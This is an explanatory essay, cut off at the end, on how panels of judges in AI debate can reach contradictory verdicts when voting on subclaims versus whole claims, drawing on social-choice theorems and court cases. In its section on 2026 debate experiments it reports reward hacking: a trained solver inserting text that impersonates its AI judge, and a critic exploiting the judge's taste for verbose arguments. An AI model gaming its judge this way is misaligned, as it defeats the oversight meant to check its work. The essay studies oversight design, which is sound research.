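# The discursive dilemma in AI debate: when judges vote on subclaims and on the whole claim

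## AI debate, subclaims and panels of judges

The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes by majority on logically connected claims and reaches contradictory results, such as accepting every reason for a conclusion but rejecting the conclusion. Lawyers, philosophers and economists developed the theory with courts and committees in mind. The same problem arises in AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, often breaking large questions into smaller claims that are easier to judge. While a single judge who reasons consistently cannot run into the dilemma, a panel of judges can. Someone then has to choose whether the panel votes on the smaller claims or on the large one.

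### The debate game

Developers shape much of a modern AI system's behaviour by rating its output and training it towards whatever rates well. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability between system and supervisor widens. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for very capable systems, which does not rely on human overseers alone once systems are sufficiently powerful. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which a second, equally capable system points out the first one's mistakes.

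*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning, and a model can practise against a copy of itself, as Go programs do.

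In their example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because each objection shows where to look next.

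The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and his co-authors treat this assumption as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They proved that, in an idealised case, a judge limited to quick calculations who hears two perfect debaters can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge, shown only an answer and some supporting evidence, can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

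A verdict can serve as a training reward or as a decision to accept or reject a particular proposal. A reward makes the winner's behaviour more likely, and after training the model can answer without a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that decisions usually take a simpler form, in which one person questions one model and then accepts or rejects its answer. Researchers call this consultancy and usually use it as the baseline for debate. The distinction matters for panels because a reward can be a fraction, such as the share of judges who sided with a debater, while a decision must be yes or no.

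### Breaking a claim into subclaims

The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies to the counterpoints, far too large for anyone to read. In a debate, the two sides follow one path through it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are a certain number of primes below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them all. The debater must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half and the opponent points again, until a single number is left for the judge to test. Before that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

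Arithmetic ties the halves to the total there, and nobody disputes how. Most questions that people want to put to AI systems are less tidy. Take a claim that will serve as the example from here on: "this plan should be approved". Call it the root claim, the one the debate is meant to settle. It rests on three subclaims:

- the plan would work;
- it is fair to those affected;
- it is affordable.

The connection rule specifies how the root claim depends on its subclaims. Here, the plan merits approval if and only if all three subclaims are true, so the root claim is conjunctive. A disjunctive root claim needs only one true subclaim. For example, "this plan needs more work" would be disjunctive if failure on any of the three counts were enough. The proponent defends the root claim and the opponent attacks it. Either may be the dishonest one.

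Splitting the claim can make it easier to judge. Deciding whether the plan would work requires a forecast and deciding whether it is affordable requires a budget, and a judge who would struggle with "should we approve this?" may manage each of those separately. In recursive versions of debate, the debaters split the subclaims as well. The risk is in combining the answers afterward. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses leaving safety research to AI agents, warns that even correct pieces of research can combine into an overconfident whole.

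### Where debate stood in 2026

For years, experiments on debate had mixed results, with the clearest gains when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Two papers from 2026 show more clearly what debate can do when the debaters have no such advantage.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's ratings serve as the reward for training another. The method is prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge evaluated it. In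 the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge evaluated it and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The gain from debate is small, and the authors care more about what happened after the peak. As training continued, the baseline's accuracy declined and the solver learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge, while accuracy with debate held steady. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that stays near its best is more useful than the two-point gain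 suggests.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured verbose arguments. With no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every exchange. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the designers restrict them somehow.

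They also had the solver, with no critic present, set out its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check one at a time. Splitting the work did not by itself protect the judge, and accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The team did not test this format with a critic to point out the weak step, which would be closer to debate over subclaims.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones, leaving training aside. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic. They scored the judges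 by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those three, the gain came mostly from judges endorsing wrong answers less often; the rate fell by 7 to 10 points. Elasky and his co-authors attribute the difference between pairings to what they call a usable advantage. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at spotting errors, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of merely reporting that somebody objected. In one of the pairings where debate had no measurable effect, judges who reached correct verdicts had verified the answer themselves in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A single opening critique supplied almost all of the benefit,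 and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Elasky and his co-authors acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample, and the usable-advantage condition is a hypothesis that fits those results.

Both papers use only problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can turn a vague judgment into smaller objections and local claims that a judge handles more reliably than the original answer, but they did not test this. The use of subclaims generally rests on the same hope. Kenton's team warns that on questions of value a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive or flattering. Of the three subclaims about the plan, fairness is clearly the one that raises a question of value.

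### Why use a panel

Both papers also rely on a single judge. Kenton's team collected eight votes on every solution, but all eight came from the same model and were averaged to smooth the reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes one judge per debate as the norm in earlier experiments. Its own experiment used panels, but the panels judged only the whole question.

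Until recently, panels in debate were mostly a proposal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, included the idea in its 2025 research priorities. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* starts from the ways human raters go wrong, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The institute then poses open questions: whether pooling several raters' responses would improve training, whether confident raters should count for more, and whether it helps if raters talk to each other first.

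The main reason to use a panel is accuracy, since errors in different directions cancel out. A panel might also make it harder to win by exploiting errors in the judges' reasoning instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on the next. Judges also rarely come to a debate with an open mind, and a lone judge's prior beliefs carry directly into the verdict. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 in its experiments because people hold strong prior beliefs about them.

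However, errors cancel only if the judges make different ones, and AI judges mostly make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine language models carried about as much information as those of two to two and a half independent voters, and their majority vote was not noticeably better than the best single member. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for three-member juries of smaller models. The best jury scored 89.61%, while the best individual judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. On accuracy alone, the case for a panel of AI judges is weak unless its members make different errors.

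Questions of value give another, arguably better, reason for panels. The institute's agenda assumes that the output has some quality that is knowable in principle, even if the raters cannot see it yet, and fairness may not be such a quality. Two careful judges can agree on who gains from the plan, who loses and by how much, and still disagree about whether it is fair, with no answer key to show which of them is wrong. If only one of them judges, that person's values determine the verdict, and the model learns to satisfy those values in training. A panel spreads that power, much as a council does, though nine copies of one model would spread very little of it.

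There is little evidence on such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a debate experiment on subjective questions and defends that choice against the view that tests of scalable oversight need questions with verifiable answers.

### Two ways for a panel to vote

Suppose three judges have read the same debate about the plan. Under the premise-based rule, they vote separately on whether the plan would work, whether it is fair and whether it is affordable, but not on whether to approve it. The panel then applies the connection rule, approving the plan if each subclaim has majority support and rejecting it otherwise.

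Under the conclusion-based rule, the judges vote once, on whether to approve. Each judge privately weighs the three subclaims and votes yes only if satisfied on all of them, and the majority decides the verdict. Every panel vote described so far used this rule, including the eight votes in Kenton's training runs. The names come from the academic literature on combining judgments, where the subclaims are premises and the root claim is the conclusion.

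Suppose all three judges think the plan would work and is affordable, but two of them think it is unfair. Under the premise-based rule, the judges vote 3–0 that the plan would work, 1–2 that it is fair and 3–0 that it is affordable, so it is rejected. Under the conclusion-based rule, they vote 1–2 on approval, and the plan is rejected again. The only difference is that the premise-based votes also record that the plan failed on fairness, so its proposers can see what to fix and an auditor can see which part of the debate to reread.

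The two rules had to give the same result in that case, because the judges were divided on only one subclaim and the vote on approval repeated the vote on fairness. When judges are divided on two or more subclaims, the rules may give different results.

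## How votes on the subclaims and on the whole claim come apart

The standard example comes from two American legal scholars, Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. A plaintiff accuses a defendant of breaking a contract and asks for damages. Under a simplified version of contract law, the defendant owes damages if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. "The defendant owes damages" is therefore a conjunctive root claim with two subclaims. Three judges hear the case and reach these opinions:

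| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant breach it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 |

Judge A thinks the contract was binding but the defendant did not break it, so the defendant owes nothing. Judge B thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was never binding, so the defendant owes nothing. Judge C thinks the defendant broke a binding contract and must pay. All three accept the law and apply it correctly to the facts as they see them.

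Under the conclusion-based rule, the court counts the votes in the last column and the defendant wins. Under the premise-based rule, it counts those in the first two columns, finds a valid contract and a breach, and orders the defendant to pay. The same opinions produce opposite verdicts depending on which votes the court counts, which Kornhauser and Sager call the doctrinal paradox. They returned to the example in *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) and put "Y / N" in the bottom right corner of their table.

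The paradox is possible because the two majorities include different judges. Judges A and C think the contract was valid, while B and C think the defendant breached it. Only C belongs to both majorities, so only C votes for damages, and A and B outvote C.

Two majorities on a panel of three always share at least one judge, so with two subclaims somebody must accept the root claim. With three subclaims, there may be nobody. Suppose the judges of the plan from the previous section each object to something different:

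| | Would it work? | Is it fair? | Is it affordable? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) presents this pattern as the three-premise version of the paradox. The premise-based rule approves a plan that every judge would reject. This result is defensible because each judge rejects the plan for a different reason, which the other two consider mistaken. But approval is correct only if all three objections are wrong.

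### Why the rules disagree in only one direction

In both tables, the root claim is accepted under the premise-based rule and rejected under the conclusion-based rule. The opposite cannot happen with a conjunctive claim if each judge is consistent and accepts the connection rule.

Whenever the conclusion-based rule accepts a conjunctive claim, the premise-based rule accepts it too. Suppose a majority votes to approve the plan. Each judge in that majority must also believe that the plan would work, that it is fair and that it is affordable, since otherwise they would have voted against it. The same judges therefore form a majority for every subclaim. In general, if *r* of *n* judges accept the root claim, at least *r* accept each subclaim, so when *r* is more than *n*/2, every subclaim passes.

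The argument doesn't work in reverse, because each subclaim can win a majority even when no majority accepts all of them. For any profile (the full table of which judge accepts which claim), the proponent of a conjunctive claim therefore does at least as well under the premise-based rule as under the conclusion-based rule. This doesn't show which rule is harder to exploit, because a debater's arguments change the profile.

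Sometimes the votes on the subclaims show that both rules give the same result. Every judge who rejects the root claim must have voted against at least one subclaim. If a panel of nine casts only four "no" votes across all the subclaims, at most four judges can reject the root claim, so the claim passes under either rule.

With more "no" votes, the panel's decision on the plan can depend on who cast them. Suppose nine judges vote 7–2 for each of the three subclaims about the plan. If the same two judges cast all the "no" votes, the panel would also approve the plan 7–2. If six different judges cast them, it would reject the plan 3–6. A published tally would show 7–2 on each subclaim in both cases, so an auditor needs the individual ballots to tell whether the rules gave the same result.

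The proof also depends on the two conditions on the judges. A judge might think the plan slightly unfair but vote to approve it because it would save many lives. That judge doesn't accept that approval requires fairness. If two of three judges reason this way, the panel can vote 1–2 on fairness and 3–0 for approval, which is the disagreement that the proof rules out. The connection rule is then at fault because it doesn't describe how these judges decide. A careless judge who accepts the rule but fails to apply it could cause the same kind of disagreement. List assumes that judges are consistent but doesn't claim that real people are. Language models may not be consistent either, especially if they answer each question separately.

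### When one subclaim is enough

For a disjunctive claim, the rules can disagree only in the opposite direction, with the conclusion-based rule accepting a claim that the premise-based rule rejects. For example, a judge who rejects the claim that the plan needs more work must think that the plan has none of the three faults. If a majority rejects the claim, the same majority rejects each alleged fault, so the premise-based rule rejects the claim as well.

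List obtains this result by replacing every claim with its negation. If a claim holds exactly when at least one ground holds, then it fails exactly when every ground fails, which is the conjunctive case again. For example, the three judges who each found a different fault in the plan all agree that it needs more work, but only one of them believes in any particular fault, so no fault gets a majority under the premise-based rule. Whether the question is "should we approve it?" or "does it need more work?", the plan passes under the premise-based rule but not under the conclusion-based rule.

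The U.S. Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949). An insurance company from the District of Columbia had sued a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland. The Constitution allows federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. The Court had held in 1805 that District residents were not citizens of a state for this purpose, according to Quimbee's case brief, *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co*. In 1940, Congress passed an act that opened the federal courts to them anyway. The trial court held the act unconstitutional and dismissed the suit, and the court of appeals agreed.

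The justices considered two grounds on which the act might be valid. The District might count as a state after all under Article III, the part of the Constitution that deals with the courts. Alternatively, Congress might be able to open the courts to its residents by using its power to govern the District, under Article I. Either ground would have been enough. The nine justices divided as follows:

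| Justices | Does the District count as a state? | Is the power to govern it enough? | Is the act valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Total | no, 2–7 | no, 3–6 | yes, 5–4 |

The Court followed the majority on the outcome, upheld the act and let the suit proceed. If it had voted on each ground separately, both grounds would have failed and the insurer would have lost. The decision therefore gave later courts no reason that most of the justices accepted.

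### From a problem for courts to a general dilemma

Kornhauser and Sager came to the paradox through the broader question of what changes when several judges decide a case together, which they set out to answer in *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986). Theories of how judges ought to decide cases had mostly dealt with one judge sitting alone, although panels decide the cases that shape the law.

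Kornhauser and Sager began by separating preferences from judgments. Three children voting on whether to see a film or play miniature golf express preferences, and no child is wrong. But if three stewards at a horse race disagree about whether one jockey cut off another, at least one of them is mistaken, because their votes are judgments. Kornhauser and Sager count most moral disagreements as disagreements in judgment too, because each side thinks the other is wrong even if neither can prove it. On that view, a panel's vote on whether a plan is fair is a judgment, though a sceptic about moral truth would say it rests on preferences.

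Kornhauser and Sager then asked whether consistent judges make a consistent court. They imagined three judges with different theories of free speech, who rule on laws against misleading advertisements, leaflets in public places and corporate spending on referendum campaigns. By majority vote, the court upholds the first law and strikes down the other two, a combination that none of the judges agrees with. The court is still consistent in the sense that it would decide each case the same way if it came up again, but its decisions may not fit together into a coherent view of free speech. They concluded that a court can lack a coherent view even when each of its judges has one.

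Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, corrects later writers, who often trace the doctrinal paradox to this article. According to Mongin, the paradox first appeared in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser and became central in the joint article of 1993. By then, the question had moved from whether a court's decisions are consistent with one another to whether its decision in a single case is consistent with its own reasons.

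Kornhauser and Sager called the two ways of voting "case-by-case" and "issue-by-issue". In case-by-case voting, each judge votes for the outcome they would have chosen alone, so the vote respects each judge's reasoning through to its conclusion. Issue-by-issue voting ensures that the court can justify its decision by the same kind of legal argument it expects of each judge. They argued that neither method is always better and that courts should choose between them deliberately, because otherwise the voting method decides the case without anyone having considered which method to use.

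In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem can arise outside courts, in any group that tries to base its decisions on shared reasons, such as a regulator, a review panel or a political party. He renamed it the discursive dilemma. The two names are often used interchangeably, but Mongin distinguishes them. He thinks the wider range of groups is a minor difference, since the original example clearly didn't depend on the voters being judges, and that the important change came in 2002, when Pettit and the political theorist Christian List restated the problem in formal logic.

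In their version, the court votes on everything, including the connection rule. Applied to the contract case, this produces four majority decisions:

- the contract was valid;
- the defendant breached it;
- the defendant owes damages if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it;
- the defendant does not owe damages.

These four statements cannot all be true. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two voting methods, and describing it requires knowing which claims are premises and which is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of majority decisions, and it can arise among any logically connected claims, even if nobody has divided them into premises and a conclusion. This generality made it possible to prove theorems about which voting methods can avoid contradictions.

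The distinction also explains why a panel may never notice the problem. If judges vote only on the subclaims, or only on the root claim, they never announce contradictory decisions. The two rules may still give different verdicts on the root claim when applied to those judges' opinions, but the panel would have to take both votes to find out.

Mongin has reservations about the more general version. Kornhauser and Sager's judges didn't vote on the legal doctrine as if it were another disputed fact. It may be better to think of the doctrine as a rule they were bound to follow than as a claim that is true or false. Designers of AI debates can likewise fix the connection rule before the debate begins or let the debaters argue about it. The proof in the previous section assumes that every judge has accepted the rule.

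The paradox also complicates the argument, which Kornhauser and Sager themselves made for courts in 1986, that panels are more accurate. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, says the contract example casts doubt on the belief that courts with several judges are wiser than single judges, for whom the two methods always agree. However, a conflict between the methods doesn't show that the panel is less accurate. One of the two verdicts is still correct, but it is hard to know which.

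### How often the rules disagree

The paradox would matter little in practice if it required a very unusual set of opinions, so List calculated how likely it is under various assumptions. His basic model has two subclaims and a conjunctive root claim. Each judge may accept both subclaims, only the first, only the second, or neither. Judges form their opinions independently, and each has the same probability of holding each of the four sets of opinions.

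Each judge can accept both subclaims, only the first, only the second or neither, so a panel of three has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of votes. The rules disagree only if one judge accepts both subclaims, another accepts only the first and the third accepts only the second, as in the contract case. Three judges can fill those roles in six ways, so if all 64 combinations are equally likely, the probability of disagreement is 6/64, or about 9%.

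That figure understates the risk for a claim that has passed. The premise-based rule accepts the root claim in only 16 of the 64 profiles, and the conclusion-based rule would reject it in six of those 16 (38%). List doesn't report this share, but it follows from his model. With three subclaims, there are 512 profiles. The premise-based rule accepts the root claim in 64 of them, and the conclusion-based rule would reject it in 42 of those 64 (66%).

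With two subclaims, the overall probability of disagreement rises towards one quarter as the panel grows. Each subclaim is as likely to win a majority as to lose one, so both win about a quarter of the time. In a large panel, only about a quarter of the judges accept both subclaims, well below the half needed to pass the root claim, so nearly every profile in which both subclaims pass is a disagreement.

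Equal probabilities are a convenient starting point, but they describe judges who decide as if at random. Small departures from equality completely change the result for large panels. The table gives List's rounded probabilities of disagreement. The four numbers at the head of each column are the percentage chances that a judge accepts both subclaims, only the first, only the second, or neither.

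| Judges | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 30, 25, 25, 20 | 55, 20, 20, 5 | 33, 33, 33, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 13% | 22% |
| 11 | 22% | 32% | 30% | 62% |
| 31 | 25% | 50% | 28% | 91% |
| 101 | 25% | 71% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 99.9% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

As a panel grows, its vote shares settle close to the underlying probabilities. In the column that starts with 30, a judge has a 55% chance of accepting each subclaim but only a 30% chance of accepting both, so a large enough panel is almost certain to pass each subclaim and reject the root claim. In the column that starts with 55, most judges accept both subclaims, so large panels pass the root claim under either rule.

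Panels of AI judges are usually much smaller than this, so the top row is more relevant to them. With three judges, those two columns differ by only two percentage points, although they lead to opposite results in the long run. The probability that the two rules disagree with three judges is six times the product of a judge's chances of accepting both subclaims, only the first, and only the second. This probability can't exceed 2/9, or about 22%, which the last column almost reaches. With three independent judges and two subclaims, the two rules will therefore give the same result at least seven times in nine.

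With enough subclaims, a root claim can fail even when a large majority of judges accepts each subclaim. Suppose a root claim needs four subclaims, each accepted by 80% of judges, and judges' opinions on the subclaims are independent. In a large panel, every subclaim passes by four to one, but only about 41% of judges (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) accept all four, so the root claim fails. With only three such subclaims, about 51% would accept all of them and the root claim would just pass.

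The same multiplication gives the share of judges who must accept each subclaim before most judges accept the whole claim. That share is about 71% for two subclaims, 84% for four, and 93% for ten, and recursive debates could easily have ten subclaims. List derives these thresholds for the accuracy of judges when every subclaim is true, and they approach 100% as the number of subclaims grows.

The two rules can also disagree on small panels. List doesn't work out the case of four subclaims with 80% support each, but under his independence assumptions the rules would give different verdicts about 28% of the time for a panel of three and about 64% of the time for a panel of nine. When the rules agree, it is almost always because the judges happen to line up more closely than the averages suggest, or because the panel rejects a subclaim.

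Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. As List points out, if judges who are right about one subclaim are always right about the other, the rules never disagree. In the example of four subclaims, 80% of judges accept the root claim if the same 20% reject all four subclaims, but only 20% accept it if a different 20% reject each one. The figure of 41% lies between these extremes, and we can't tell from the separate vote shares where a real panel would fall.

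There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental measures. Two passed and one failed, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had voted for that exact combination. They did not also vote on the package as a whole, so this isn't a full example of the paradox. It does show that very few voters may support a full set of majority decisions, even when the decisions concern related subjects.

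With AI judges, votes on the subclaims and on the whole claim may give conflicting results more or less often than List's model predicts. A judge that finds one debater more convincing overall may side with that debater on every subclaim, which would make the two results more likely to agree. A panel of similar models that make the same errors would have the same effect. A panel chosen for variety might include one judge that objects on grounds of cost and another that objects on grounds of fairness. Their objections would then fall on different subclaims, making a conflict more likely. Experiments that record only a vote on the whole claim cannot show which pattern is more common.

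## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority votes on connected claims can contradict one another, but a panel could combine ballots in other ways, such as requiring two-thirds support or giving more weight to judges with better records. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no method of combining ballots can avoid these contradictions if it must also meet four conditions, three of which majority voting meets.

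### List and Pettit's theorem

The theorem applies to panels of two or more judges who vote on two separate claims, on the claim that both are true, and on the denial of that claim. In the contract case, the four claims are "the contract was valid", "the defendant breached it", "both" and "not both". The wording of the root claim, "both", contains the connection rule, so the judges don't vote on the rule separately.

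Each judge must take a side on every claim, never accept a claim along with its denial, and accept whatever follows from the claims they accept. List and Pettit then set four conditions for the method that turns the judges' opinions into the panel's verdicts:

- It must work for every combination of opinions that such judges could hold (universal domain). A designer can't assume that awkward profiles will never come up.
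- The panel's verdicts must be as complete and consistent as each judge's opinions, and must include everything that follows from them (collective rationality).
- It must treat judges alike, so that the verdicts stay the same if two judges swap ballots (anonymity).
- It must treat claims alike (systematicity). The verdict on a claim may depend only on which judges accept it, and in the same way for every claim. If the same judges accept two claims, the panel must accept both or reject both.

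No method meets all four. For a panel of three, the opinions in the contract case are enough to prove it:

| | Valid | Breached | Both | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge B | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judges in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A different pair of judges supports each of the claims "valid", "breached" and "not both". Systematicity makes the panel's verdict on a claim depend only on which judges support it, and anonymity then makes it depend only on how many do. The panel must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because it holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that these are not both true. If it rejects them, it must accept "both", because it has to accept either a claim or its negation. But "both" implies that the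 contract was valid, which the panel has rejected.

The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a method that accepts a claim on one vote or only on three. For larger odd panels, List and Pettit add judges in pairs. One member of each pair accepts "valid", "breached" and "both", while the other accepts only "not both". Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the claims still have equal support. On an even panel, the judges can split equally between "both" and "not both", and the panel must then accept the two together or reject them together.

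Giving some judges more weight doesn't help either. Mongin reports a stronger version of the theorem by Pauly and van Hees, who replaced anonymity with the much weaker condition that no single judge dictates every verdict. Allowing inconsistent judges doesn't help, because a method that fails with perfectly consistent judges still fails when the panel can also include inconsistent ones.

### What each voting rule gives up

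Systematicity is the hardest of the four conditions to defend. As Mongin objects, it treats premises and conclusions as interchangeable, although subclaims are reasons for the root claim and not the other way round. List (2002) points out in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that both voting rules in this debate violate systematicity, though in different ways.

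Under the premise-based rule, votes on the root claim don't count. Suppose Judge A decides that the contract was invalid after all. A still opposes damages, so no judge's opinion on damages has changed. But the vote on validity goes from 2–1 to 1–2, which changes the panel's verdict on damages from yes to no. The rule therefore violates independence, the part of systematicity that requires the group's verdict on a claim to depend only on the judges' opinions on that claim. But it still produces complete and consistent verdicts from any profile and counts every judge equally.

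The conclusion-based rule gives up completeness as well as equal treatment of claims. Two votes out of three establish the root claim but not a subclaim such as "the contract was valid", on which the panel gives no verdict. When the panel rejects damages, it implies that at least one subclaim is false without identifying which. This may not matter to a panel that needs only the final answer. The verdict is always consistent, because the panel decides only between the root claim and its denial.

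List and Pettit call the premise-based rule a priority strategy, because some claims take priority and determine the rest. It requires agreement on which claims take priority, and logic alone can't decide that. One judge might conclude that the plan should be approved because it is fair. Another might be more confident that the plan is wrong than that any given subclaim is true, and conclude that one of the subclaims must be false.

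### Keeping independence without treating claims alike

A panel that finds systematicity too strict could keep only independence, which requires that the votes on each claim alone decide that claim. It could then require a two-thirds vote on whether the plan would work but only a simple majority on whether it is fair. Later theorems show the limits of such rules. Most also require unanimity, meaning that the panel accepts any claim every judge accepts, and their results depend on how tightly the claims are connected.

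The main test uses conditional entailment. One claim conditionally entails a second if it implies the second when combined with other claims on the list. Those other claims must be compatible with the first and must not imply the second on their own. For example, "valid" conditionally entails "both", because "valid" and "breached" together imply it. A list is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every claim to every other, including its own denial.

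Most lists also meet a further technical condition. Some set of claims on the list must be minimally inconsistent, meaning that they can't all be true but would be consistent if any one were dropped. Replacing some even number of them with their denials must make the set consistent. "Valid", "breached" and "not both" form such a set, because denying the first two makes it consistent: a contract can be neither valid nor breached.

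Dokow and Holzman proved two results for three or more judges. If a list meets both conditions, the only method that satisfies independence and unanimity and always gives complete, consistent verdicts is to adopt the opinions of one judge, the dictator. If the list fails either condition, some other method also meets these requirements. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, independently proved that the two conditions lead to a dictator. An earlier version by Nehring and Puppe needs only path-connectedness but assumes that extra support for a claim never turns its acceptance into rejection.

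Comparisons between options are path-connected. When judges compare three plans in pairs, "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" together imply "A is better than C", and similar steps link all the comparisons. Dietrich and List used this to derive Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining preferences, for the case of rankings without ties. In that theorem, too, only a dictatorship meets all the conditions.

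The contract claims are different because no chain of inferences leads from denying one claim to accepting another. If the contract was invalid, "both" is false. If "both" is false but the defendant did breach, the contract was invalid. A method without a dictator must therefore exist, and Mongin describes one that accepts each of "valid", "breached" and "both" only if all the judges accept it, and otherwise rejects it. This method treats the judges alike, but it lets any one of them block any of those claims. Its verdicts can't contradict each other, since all the judges accept "both" exactly when all of them accept each part.

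Another theorem by Nehring and Puppe shows that some such veto is unavoidable. It covers any list that contains the subclaims and a root claim built logically from at least two of them, so it applies to the plan. If every consistent set of verdicts is possible and extra support never hurts a claim, then under independence at least one judge can block some claim or its denial.

| Claims on the ballot | What independence and unanimity allow |
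|---|---|
| One claim and its denial | Majority voting, with an odd panel |
| Two subclaims and a conjunctive root claim, with a fixed connection rule | Methods that give at least one judge a veto, if extra support never hurts |
| The same claims and the connection rule, in classical logic | One judge decides everything |
| Pairwise comparisons of three plans | One judge decides everything |

The third row is a reason to fix the connection rule in advance instead of letting the judges vote on it, but only under a questionable reading of "if and only if". Suppose a judge thinks damages also require proof of a loss. That judge rejects the rule that validity and breach are enough, but may still accept validity, breach and damages in a case where the plaintiff did suffer a loss. In classical logic these judgments are contradictory, because denying the rule means that damages and the conjunction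 of the two subclaims have different truth values in this case. Mongin thinks this misrepresents legal reasoning, so he replaces the classical connective with one from conditional logic, which doesn't have that implication. The list is then no longer path-connected, and the proof of dictatorship fails.

The theorem also doesn't cover some ordinary arguments. Dietrich and List open with three claims: carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold; if they do, the planet will warm; the planet will warm. Majority votes on these claims can be inconsistent, but the theorem doesn't apply because the list isn't path-connected. A voting rule can also avoid having a dictator and still treat judges unequally. Dietrich and List (2009) write in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that, before their work, it was only partly known which lists of claims permit equal treatment.

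### A safeguard for unanimous panels

The premise-based rule can approve a plan that every judge would reject, as it did when three judges each found a different fault. An obvious safeguard is to follow the judges whenever they all agree on the root claim. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) examines what we would have to give up to adopt this safeguard.

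They don't assume majority voting. They require only that the votes on each subclaim decide that subclaim, and that the panel accept any claim, including the root claim or its denial, that all the judges accept. They then identify three conditions on the way the claims are connected, counting the denial of a subclaim as a subclaim too:

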